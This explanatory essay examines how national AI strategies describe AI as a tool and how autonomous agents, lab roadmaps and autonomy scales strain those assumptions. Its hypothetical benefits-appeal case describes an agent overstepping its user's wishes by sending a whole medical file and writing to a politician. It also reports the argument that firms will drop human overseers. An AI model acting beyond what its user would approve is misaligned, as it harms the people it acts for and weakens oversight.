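# National AI strategies written for AI as a tool, and what autonomous agents do to them

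## National AI strategies, tools and agents

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, adopting and governing artificial intelligence (AI). Canada released one of the earliest in 2017, and dozens of governments have followed. A ministry for industry, science or digital affairs, or an office close to the head of government, usually drafts the strategy in consultation with companies and universities. Britain's government commissioned its 2025 action plan from a technology investor, while the American plan of the same year came from the White House.

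Most strategies cover infrastructure (computing centres and the electricity to run them), data (which public records to open to researchers and firms), skills, adoption by businesses and public services, and safety. A provision is one concrete commitment, target, programme or rule in any of these areas, such as funding for a computing centre or a target for the share of small firms that use AI.

A national AI strategy usually has no legal force of its own. Ministers can drop its targets without breaking any law, and citizens can rarely sue over them. By contrast, courts enforce laws, and firms face penalties for breaking the rules that regulators make under those laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, places legal duties on companies that build AI systems and on organisations that use them. Strategies steer budgets and government purchasing, and officials draw on them when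 drafting later laws. An assumption about what AI is can therefore pass from a strategy into training schemes, contracts and statutes without anyone having argued for it.

Recent national AI strategies mostly treat AI as a tool that a person uses for a task they choose. This tool framing fits chatbots well but fits AI agents less well because of how developers build agents.

### What an agent is made of

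An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions through software or other systems, with limited human direction. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model returns one output for each input. A developer makes an agent by placing the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model produces text that names the next action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software stops it.

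In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the documentation of six AI developers. They treat running in a loop as the dividing line for agency. On their account, a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can change a database has a great deal.

Memory lets the agent carry information between steps, and sometimes from week to week. Some agents also start other agents. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French national institute for digital research, describes systems in which one agent breaks the goal into parts, others search for information and another checks the results for errors.

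*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applied a working test with four conditions. To be included, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, manage at least three tool uses in a row from a general instruction, have permission to change things on a computer and not just read them, and adapt to new tasks.

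### One appeal, two systems

Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's disability benefit. She pastes the decision letter into a chatbot and asks for a draft appeal. She corrects the date of her diagnosis in the draft, strikes out a sentence that overstates her case, and posts the appeal. A citation to a nonexistent regulation would reach the office only if she missed it.

Now suppose she gives an agent the same letter and access to her email and her online benefits account, and tells it to get the decision reversed. The agent opens the account and downloads her file. The file shows that the office never received a report from her clinic, so the agent asks the clinic for it. It starts a second agent to search published tribunal rulings for similar cases, fills in the appeal form, attaches everything the clinic sent and submits it two days before the deadline. A week later an automatic email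 asks for proof of address. The agent finds an electricity bill in her inbox and uploads it at three in the morning. When the office misses its own deadline for a reply, the agent writes to the complaints team and then to her member of parliament.

The user chose the goal, but the agent decided to send the clinic's whole file when one report would have been enough, and to involve a politician. She might have refused both. The official who opens the complaint may not know that software wrote it. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

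Who is at fault for the oversharing is already in dispute. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned of agents with access to more personal data than they need. Osmond and Jego respond that an agent does not widen its own purpose, and that the fault lies with a developer who failed to restrict its access. Restricting access is the right remedy, but the developer must then decide in advance which of a stranger's documents an agent may send to whom.

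### Five levels of autonomy

Many products fall between the two versions of the appeal. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user. Their scale applies to the appeal as follows.

| Level | User's role | The appeal at this level | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and runs the appeal; the agent suggests wording when she asks | Everything; the agent takes no action without her |
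| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work: she phones the clinic, the agent fills in the form | Edit the plan and take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks her which grounds to stress | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops for a password or a sign-off | Approve or refuse when the agent asks |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs the appeal to the end | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

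The chatbot is at Level 1, and the agent that wrote to the politician was at Level 4 or 5, depending on whether anything would have made it stop.

Feng and colleagues built the scale to support their argument that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that even a very capable agent can stop and ask before each action. To illustrate this, they took one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and described how an agent with the same model, tools and computer would behave at each of the five levels. They separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act at all, which depends on the tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy and little agency. They also warn that a Level 4 user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears on the screen, which is a problem for any rule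 requiring human approval.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a different scale. It adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, from no autonomy to full autonomy, and separately rates agents on their effect on the world, the complexity of their goals and their generality. The separate ratings distinguish a financial adviser that only recommends trades from one that executes trades worth millions. Osmond and Jego object to levels because a system either runs in a loop or does not. This is true of the architecture, but how often the loop stops for a person is a matter of degree, and a government that wants to require human involvement has to specify how often.

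### Why definitions differ

Companies define agents with their own products in mind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a result, calling agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its rival Anthropic describes a mechanism, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare these definitions and link such differences to users' confusion about what agents can do and when a person should step in. For *Lost in Definition*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared company definitions on seven features and found that only autonomy was common to all. Even on autonomy the companies differ, since IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents. According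 to the analysts, a vendor can call simple automation an agent to oversell it, or call a powerful system an assistant to avoid scrutiny.

Governments have a different reason to diverge, because most already regulate "AI systems" and tend to fit agents into that category. According to Osmond and Jego, there is no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "AI agent" for a single system that acts with some autonomy. It generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents working over long periods, as it explains in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. In the benefits case, software that did all the work alone would be an agent. If it started a second agent to search the rulings, it would begin to look like agentic AI, although the claimant would notice no difference.

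### The older argument over tool AI

People debated whether AI should act or only advise long before language models could do either well. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

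Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can always choose the summary. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and he expected advanced AI to take the same form by default. A tool of this kind would have no goal of its own to advance and so no reason to mislead its user. He answered the objection that competitors would build agents anyway, in a race for power, by arguing that the remedy was security against reckless people, and that a theory of how to make agents friendly would not restrain them.

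Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made the opposing case in two parts. The economic part starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If human review takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed, so the owner has a reason to remove the overseer. Human checks also lose value as the machine improves. In tournaments that paired people with chess programs, players at first added a good deal, but by around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People also want outcomes more than advice. In Gwern's example, they want to be at their destination without doing the driving.

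The other part concerns intelligence. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source, and these choices improve its answers as well as its actions. An agent can also only give answers, as a tool does, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The argument about intelligence addresses peak performance but not safety. The economic argument is stronger, but its force depends on *h*. In the benefits appeal, the claimant takes a minute to sign and waits several months, so removing her signature would save almost no time. A company that files ten thousand appeals a month is under real pressure to drop the check, because each signature takes staff time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to persist.

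Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, partly changed his view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He granted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools, but he still thought the tool approach had some potential. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also argued against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idea he traced to an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed thinking in terms of AI services instead.

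Commercial development has so far supported Gwern's view. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, 24 were new or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Karnofsky was wrong more about the default than about whether calculating could be separated from executing. Developers can still separate the two by running the same model as a chatbot instead of an agent, or by making the agent wait for approval.

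People who call agents tools today often use the word differently from Karnofsky. Inria argues that agentic AI is a tool in the sense that people can direct it toward good outcomes and limit the harm. Karnofsky would have classed the same systems as agents because they take actions. Inria's sense of the word depends on working controls, and Inria doubts in its paper that technical progress on control will keep pace with autonomous capabilities.

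### Four assumptions

The tool framing is accurate at Level 1. Above that level, four of its assumptions become less reliable, at different points and for different reasons.

Strategies written for AI as a tool assume that a person starts and supervises the work. The assumption has two parts: human initiation, meaning that a person starts each use of AI and knows it has started, and human oversight, meaning that a person can follow, correct or stop the system while it works. The claimant started her agent once, but an incoming email triggered the upload at three in the morning, while she was asleep. Staufer and colleagues report that browser-based agents on the market can already run in the background and respond to such triggers.

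A bounded task is one whose purpose, steps and possible effects someone can state in advance. The AI Act relies on a version of this idea when it regulates systems by their "intended purpose". In the appeal, the purpose was clear from the start, but the agent worked out the steps only as it read the file and met obstacles.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain what happened and bear the consequences. That party could be the developer (which builds the model or system), the deployer (which puts it to use) or the user. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* uses a mistaken purchase from an airline to show why responsibility can be hard to assign. The deployer could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate the purchase and the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others.

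National strategies written for AI as a tool assume that it will assist workers rather than replace them. This is augmentation, in which workers keep their jobs and can do more, as opposed to automation, in which AI does the work instead. A welfare adviser with a chatbot can draft letters for more claimants in a day and still argues each case. An agent acting for a claimant could do most of the adviser's work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect agents that can handle more complex goals to substitute for human labour in some fields. Whether advisers lose work also depends on how many of the people who appeal using an agent would never have found an adviser.

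## How the strategy texts describe AI

Few governments define AI in a strategy and then base the provisions on that definition. Officials reveal what they take AI to be in the nouns they choose, such as tool, assistant or agent, and in how they plan to divide work between people and software. Sometimes the nouns imply a different view of AI than the plans do.

Four national governments and the European Union published or revised AI strategies between April 2025 and June 2026. The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) in April 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. In August, eight years after China's first national AI strategy, its State Council issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), an instruction to provinces and ministries. The Commission added its *Apply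 AI Strategy* (2025) in October to get more firms and public bodies to use AI. The UK government had launched a plan of fifty actions in January 2025, and ministers counted 38 of them as met in a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney announced *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026, according to the government press release *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

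In the table, "supervision" is short for the assumption that a person starts and oversees the work.

| Author and date | Words for AI | Mentions of agents | Assumptions that the provisions need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House, July 2025 | "essential tools"; "complementing their work—not replacing it" | None | Supervision and augmentation, for staff access to models and for skills training; neither, for automated military workflows |
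| UK government, January 2026 | "AI tools"; "AI-assisted" X-rays; an "AI augmented" planning tool | None | Supervision, for X-rays and planning; augmentation, for training ten million workers |
| European Commission, April and October 2025 | "human centric" (April); "an essential tool" for internal security (October) | October: in the opening paragraph, and in plans for factories and space | Bounded tasks, where firms weigh the benefits and risks of a use in advance |
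| China's State Council, August 2025 | "intelligent agents"; "human-computer coordination" | Five, including adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | Supervision, in health care and in the list of risks; augmentation in a weaker form, since agents go first to jobs that lack workers |
| Government of Canada, June 2026 | "a critical piece of technology"; "a tool improving their lives" | Several, including "trusted AI agents" for students | Supervision and accountability, in public services; augmentation, in industry; bounded tasks, for product certification |

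### Tools in Washington, agents in Beijing

The American plan uses the phrase "essential tools" narrowly, in a passage on bias where the White House observes that AI systems shape how Americans consume information and must therefore be trustworthy. Here, an AI system answers a question and a person reads the answer. The plan later uses "tools" in the same sense when it requires federal agencies to give every employee who could benefit from advanced language models access to "such tools", along with training.

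The plan never uses the terms "AI agent" or "agentic". It uses "autonomous" only for drones, which it lists among the products of future factories, and for a Defense Department proving ground for "AI & Autonomous Systems". It has no term for office software that acts without a person at each step, though one research programme would still cover such software. The White House concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it proposes that a defence research agency fund work on interpretability and "AI control systems". That research would be useful to anyone trying to keep an agent within limits, whether or not the drafters had agents in mind.

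China's State Council mentioned agents in five places just a month later, so the date of the plan does not explain the omission. Two of the mentions are targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and intelligent agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), an English-language report from the Shanghai Municipal Government, gives the same figures. The other mentions call for agents in service industries from finance and law to logistics, for agents as a new form of work, and for companies that sell "Agent as a Service".

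The targets are weaker than they look because each combines agents and devices in a single figure. The State Council defines smart devices as connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. People replace their phones every few years, and new phones come with AI features, so the country could pass 90% with very few agents at work. The State Council also doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of, which might be people, households or firms. The targets are good evidence that Chinese officials want agents in wide use, but they give little indication of how many agents the officials expect.

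KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035*, an article in the business press, describes the document as a change of outlook, in which AI is no longer "solely" a tool for upgrading industry and becomes critical infrastructure. Two provisions support this reading more strongly than the targets do. The State Council wants agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, which treats the agent as the worker. It also wants government services to include "proactive planning" and paperwork automated from start to finish. A service that plans ahead starts before the citizen asks. In the benefits appeal, the welfare office's software would detect that the clinic report was missing and request it, and the claimant might never learn that anything had been wrong.

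Elsewhere, the State Council still describes AI as a tool, referring to "assisted diagnosis" in medicine and coordination between people and computers in research and teaching. The risks it names are the opacity of models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. All of these would worry someone reading a model's output. But an agent can also cause harm without making a false or biased statement, for example by sending a whole medical file to the wrong office. The text also calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, but it does not settle who is responsible for an agent's actions.

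### Agents as something to fund or hand out

The European Commission mentions agents in the first paragraph of its strategy, in a list of technologies that includes general-purpose models and digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a machine or factory. It commits to supporting the development of "AI agents adapted to manufacturing", using industrial data that companies pool through trusted third parties, and to backing "agentic AI systems" for space, with safety built into the design. The same document describes AI as "an essential tool" for internal security, which is almost the White House's phrase. The Commission evidently sees no conflict between calling AI a tool and calling it an agent.

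The central idea of the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy is an "AI first policy", under which companies and public bodies should consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing its potential benefits and risks. Only 13.5% of European businesses use AI, and the Commission is committing about €1 billion to raising that share. Companies and public bodies can weigh the benefits and risks of a use in advance only if they can describe it, so the policy depends on the task being bounded even when the software is an agent.

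The Government of Canada's strategy, published ten months after China's and eight after the Commission's, mentions agents in more varied ways. It cites "the growing adoption of agentic AI" as a reason people need to know which systems are safe. It praises LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for building AI to oversee "the agentic systems being deployed by frontier labs". It also promises all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents", but the key action behind that promise describes the same systems as "capable, personal AI tools". The government has either classed agents as tools or used "agents" as a fashionable word for chatbots. Giving students systems at either Level 1 or Level 4 of the scale devised by Feng and colleagues would fulfil the promise.

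Singapore has been more careful with the term. Its government defined agents in a framework written specifically for them, which is quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review. According to the framework, there is no consensus on the definition, but the common feature is "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps. By that standard, a chatbot that drafts an essay is not an agent, but one that searches the web and creates files for the user begins to be.

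The UK government's update neither uses the word "agent" nor defines it, and instead refers to tools, assistants and "AI-powered" products. This may be because officials were reporting progress on actions they had set a year earlier, and progress reports tend to keep the vocabulary of the original plan. The government cannot have lacked information, since its own AI Security Institute had tested thirty of the most advanced models by the time of the update. A strategy's language can become outdated in this way even when the officials who maintain it know about newer systems.

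### Plans at odds with the wording

In its AI plan, the White House promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, not replacing it. It also asks the Defense Department to sort and evaluate the workflows in its main operations and support functions and to list those it should automate first. Once a workflow runs successfully on AI, the department "should strive to permanently transition that workflow" as quickly as practicable. The plan does not define success or ask the department to keep staff who could do the work by hand if the software failed.

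The two can be reconciled if the department moves its staff to other duties, so that AI replaces tasks and complements people. Nothing in the provision requires that, however, and the plan does not rely on it. Its chapter on workers asks the Labor Department to use its discretionary money to rapidly retrain people who lose jobs to AI, and asks the statistical agencies to study displacement and wages. Neither measure would be needed if AI were certain to replace nobody.

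The UK government is paying for an "AI augmented decision-making tool" to speed up the work of the officers who rule on planning applications. It published the tender in November 2025 and set targets of regional trials by May 2026 and national use from 2027. The first aim is to halve the time for the most straightforward applications, and the longer-term ambition is "near-instant decisions".

Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks in Gwern's argument against tool AI, shows how far augmenting officials is from making decisions near-instant. Suppose an application for a garden wall takes eight weeks, and a planning officer spends two hours of that reading it and deciding. The rest is waiting and paperwork. If software removed all of it, the officer could still give the case two hours and the applicant would have an answer the same day. The tool would have augmented the officer in the ordinary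 sense. A near-instant decision requires removing the two hours as well. The officer could still write the rules in advance, check a sample of decisions afterwards or handle complaints, and that may be enough for a garden wall. But it is a different job, and "augmented" no longer describes how the decision is made.

Canada has a milder version of the problem. The safety chapter of its strategy warns that wider adoption means AI systems "will make consequential decisions about Canadians' lives", and lists hiring, lending, health care and public services. The adoption chapter promises a "human-in-the-loop" approach in the federal government, which would keep people in charge of "meaningful decisions and tasks". That promise doesn't cover private employers and lenders, so the two statements don't conflict for them. For public services, which both statements cover, any conflict depends on which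 decisions officials count as meaningful.

The tool framing assumes both human initiation and human oversight, but a system can have one without the other. CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, continuously monitors blood pressure, heart rate and other data and alerts doctors and nurses hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital switched it on. Nobody starts CHARTWatch for a particular patient, but a clinician still decides what to do about each warning, and Karnofsky would have called the system a tool.

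### What researchers have counted

Five sets of documents from rich or powerful places may not be typical. In the widest check available, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 countries and territories. They found 95 with a published strategy, including Japan and Singapore, and another 30 with one in progress. After excluding texts that were inaccessible or not in English, they analysed 74 national strategies, counting updates separately, and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

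The researchers developed their codes inductively, by reading every strategy for recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then read every strategy again and copied out the passage that justified each code. A strategy scored 1 if a theme was present and 0 if it was absent. The method records only whether a government mentions a theme, so a passing sentence counts as much as a chapter.

The strategies agreed most on the themes that are easiest for a government to endorse. Support for national research appeared in 71 of the 74 strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, the aim of building national capacity in 61, and the aim of becoming a leader in AI in 59. Only 23 included human rights among their goals, and fewer than 35 included human dignity or diversity and inclusion as principles. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching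 commitments.

The list of codes has no entry for agents, for software that acts without instruction, or for human oversight. The nearest entries are "Human-centric", "Safe and Responsible AI", a code for anticipating changes in the labour market, and "Automate Processes, Increase Efficiency and Transparency", which Faveri and Bhasin placed under the adoption of AI in the public sector. Their two examples of that last code, from the 2024 strategies of Bangladesh and Israel, both describe automation as augmentation, a way to free workers for more valuable tasks.

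Because the codes came out of the texts, the absence of a code for autonomy is some evidence that few governments made it a theme. The evidence is weak for two reasons. First, codes for goals, approaches and principles will miss a belief so common that nobody states it, and the belief that a person operates the machine is one. Second, on Faveri and Bhasin's yearly counts, 57 of the 74 strategies date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index worked as agents. A government writing in 2019 had little to say about agents. The second reason does not apply to the seventeen later texts, but seventeen is too few to show a trend, and Faveri and Bhasin themselves doubt that percentages for single years would mean much. For future rounds of coding they propose adding computing power, control over national data and safety frameworks, but not agents.

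The study helps explain how an unexamined assumption could spread from one country to another. Faveri and Bhasin found that strategies converged faster after 2020, and they connect this to early movers such as Canada, China and Finland, whose strategic language later governments adopted. The closest match was in Africa, where national strategies follow the African Union's text on growth, ethics and data protection. The researchers suggest that governments with few AI specialists may use the regional document as a template. They did not test that explanation, and they say the causes of convergence still need study. If it is right, many countries could adopt one influential text's view of AI without their officials ever debating it.

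Smaller studies add little on this point. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) examined how well governments match their objectives to the means of achieving them. Like Faveri and Bhasin, they report a frequent mismatch between ethical aims and the regulation that would serve them. But they give their sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so their results can only be a rough guide. They also review earlier work that sorted the ways governments frame AI into economic opportunity, technological sovereignty, human-centred AI and global competition, none of which concerns what the software does unaided.

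*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which covers only Canada, reduces the country's new strategy to 20 policies and nine challenges. The challenges include public trust and AI literacy, unequal access, and privacy and online harms. The researchers then had language models simulate adults with different skills, based on answers to an international survey, and rate and debate the policies. They do not present the results as an estimate of Canadian opinion. Their coding is more useful here than their simulation, since it shows how readily a strategy breaks down into separate policies whose assumptions can be examined one by one.

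### Slogans and working assumptions

A sceptic could object that this reads too much into the word "tool", which politicians use because it calms people, while officials know perfectly well what the technology can do. There is good evidence for the objection. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regard it as a threat to humanity. The Government of Canada quotes both figures and, openly using the word to win trust, recommends large public projects so that Canadians will come to see AI as "a tool improving their lives, not an abstraction or threat". Specialists also use the word loosely. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found that some of the literature on agents describes them as a tool for planning and carrying out tasks, so the word need not imply that a person directs every step. And if most governments profess ethical principles but few put them into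 effect, there is no reason to take their choice of words more seriously.

Many descriptions of AI in the strategy texts are slogans, but many provisions depend on assumptions about what AI is. One can test a description by deleting it, or supposing that its opposite is true, and checking whether every provision still serves its purpose. The description is a slogan if they all do; otherwise it expresses a working assumption, which the strategy relies on whether or not anyone wrote it down.

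The White House's phrase "essential tools" is a slogan, and its proposals on data centres, chip factories and export controls would be the same if it had written "essential agents". The distinction also makes no difference to large parts of every other strategy, because a computing centre serves a chatbot and an agent equally well. Nor does it affect most adoption targets. Canada wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and a firm counts whether a clerk uses AI to tidy up letters or the software itself manages the firm's orders.

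Only some of the policies depend on the promise that AI will complement work. If AI instead takes over many jobs outright, the White House's money for retraining displaced workers would matter more. But the plan also proposes tax-free payments by employers for training in AI skills, with the stated aim of "preserving jobs for American workers". Teaching an insurance clerk to use AI preserves her job only if the firm still wants a clerk to use it, so this provision depends on AI complementing work, whether or not the plan's introduction promises that it will. So does the British government's plan to train ten million workers in AI skills by 2030. Ministers there have hedged by creating a unit on the future of work, whose tasks include protecting communities from "the mistakes of past industrial change".

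Canada's "human-in-the-loop" is the most important phrase in these strategies, though it sounds like the emptiest. Without that person, nobody could explain a refused application to the applicant or notice that the system had misread a form. The government can claim to be accountable for its own use of AI only if that official is present and paying attention. How well this arrangement would work with agents is a separate question.

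The British planning tool shows that the assumption of human oversight can also lapse while the wording stays the same. The UK government could drop "augmented" from the tool's description without affecting the contract, so the word is a slogan. The target of a 50% cut in decision time still allows an officer to read every case, but the ambition of near-instant decisions does not. The same project would therefore go from requiring human oversight of each decision to excluding it, without changing its name.

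China's State Council has largely stopped describing AI as a tool, and writes of agents as workers and products. Yet the risks it names are those of a system whose output a person reads, and it wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" without making anyone responsible for controlling a particular agent. A government can therefore name agents and set targets for them while keeping the assumptions of the tool framing, so how often a strategy mentions agents is a poor measure of whether it is ready for them.

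Along with AI agents, the Government of Canada offers students lessons in how to use AI, with a focus on spotting bias, misinformation, privacy risks and unsafe uses. Most of these skills help a student who asks a chatbot about loans judge the answer before relying on it. A student who tells an agent to apply for a loan would mainly need to know what to forbid beforehand, because the agent may send the form before the student can check it.

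## What the AI laboratories say they are building

A laboratory roadmap is an AI company's public statement of what it intends to build and by when. Ministers who set an AI target for 2030 are planning around what companies will be selling then, so the roadmaps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can be used to check the strategies' assumptions. All three companies treat the chatbot as an early stage and want to build systems that work alone for long periods. OpenAI has been the most willing to give dates for its plans.

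### OpenAI's stages and dates

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-step scale of AI capability. The steps are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as an educated person, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that does the work of a whole organisation. The software that appealed against the benefits decision was at the third step. Software at the fifth step could run the advice charity that represents the claimant, from finding clients to arguing their cases.

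The scale has no dates, but in October 2025 OpenAI set dates for a narrower goal, automating research on AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Altman called these internal goals and said OpenAI might fail to meet them.

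OpenAI met the September 2026 target by its own definition. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that month, defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live, a technology site, objected in *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and judged the result itself. The definition is also modest, because a person still directs the work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

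OpenAI published more figures in November, which Udinmwen (2026) summarised in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it still describes as working "under human supervision". The company writes about its agents in terms that suit both tools and workers. It credits "agentic tools" with speeding up its research, and reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That ratio counts the agents' running time, so it doesn't show that they produced three times as much as people. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities and decide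 which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

### Anthropic's forecast and its brake

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote employee does. It would take on an assignment lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions when necessary. He contrasts this with a system that only answers questions. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

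By June, Amodei expected powerful AI soon if scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data, held for another year or two. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments facing this pace to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

In the autumn, Amodei began arguing that companies should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that capabilities had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people.

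Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

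### Google DeepMind's ladder

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has been vaguer about dates but unusually clear about the difference between a tool and an agent. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues, most of whom then worked there, proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They also proposed a separate scale for autonomy, on which AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent. They argued that greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but that people may still choose a lower one. Feng and colleagues made much the same point about developers' choices in their own five levels.

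In 2025 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, set out a plan to turn the company's Gemini models into a universal assistant that plans and acts for the user on any device. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which the company's safety researchers wrote the same year, describes the timing as highly uncertain but considers it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030.

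| Company | What it describes | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research intern under human direction | September 2026 | Dated target, met |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Dated target |
| OpenAI | AI that does the work of an organisation | None | Aspiration |
| Anthropic | Starting to pretrain its next model | January 2027 | Dated plan, after a delay |
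| Anthropic | AI that builds its own successor | Possibly 2027 or early 2028 | Forecast of something Amodei wants the law to prevent |
| Google DeepMind | A universal assistant | None | Aspiration |
| Google DeepMind | Powerful AI | Plausibly by 2030 | Forecast |

Companies can abandon these dates as freely as ministers can drop targets in a strategy. Britain's programme to train ten million workers in AI skills runs to 2030, and Canada's target for business adoption runs to 2034. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, its automated researcher will arrive nearly two years before the British programme ends and about six years before Canada's deadline. Many students would then take a course designed around chatbots in 2026 after companies had moved on to selling other products.

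### How METR measures a time horizon

The companies' dates are intentions. For comparison, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the task's length. One way to write that curve is

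*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

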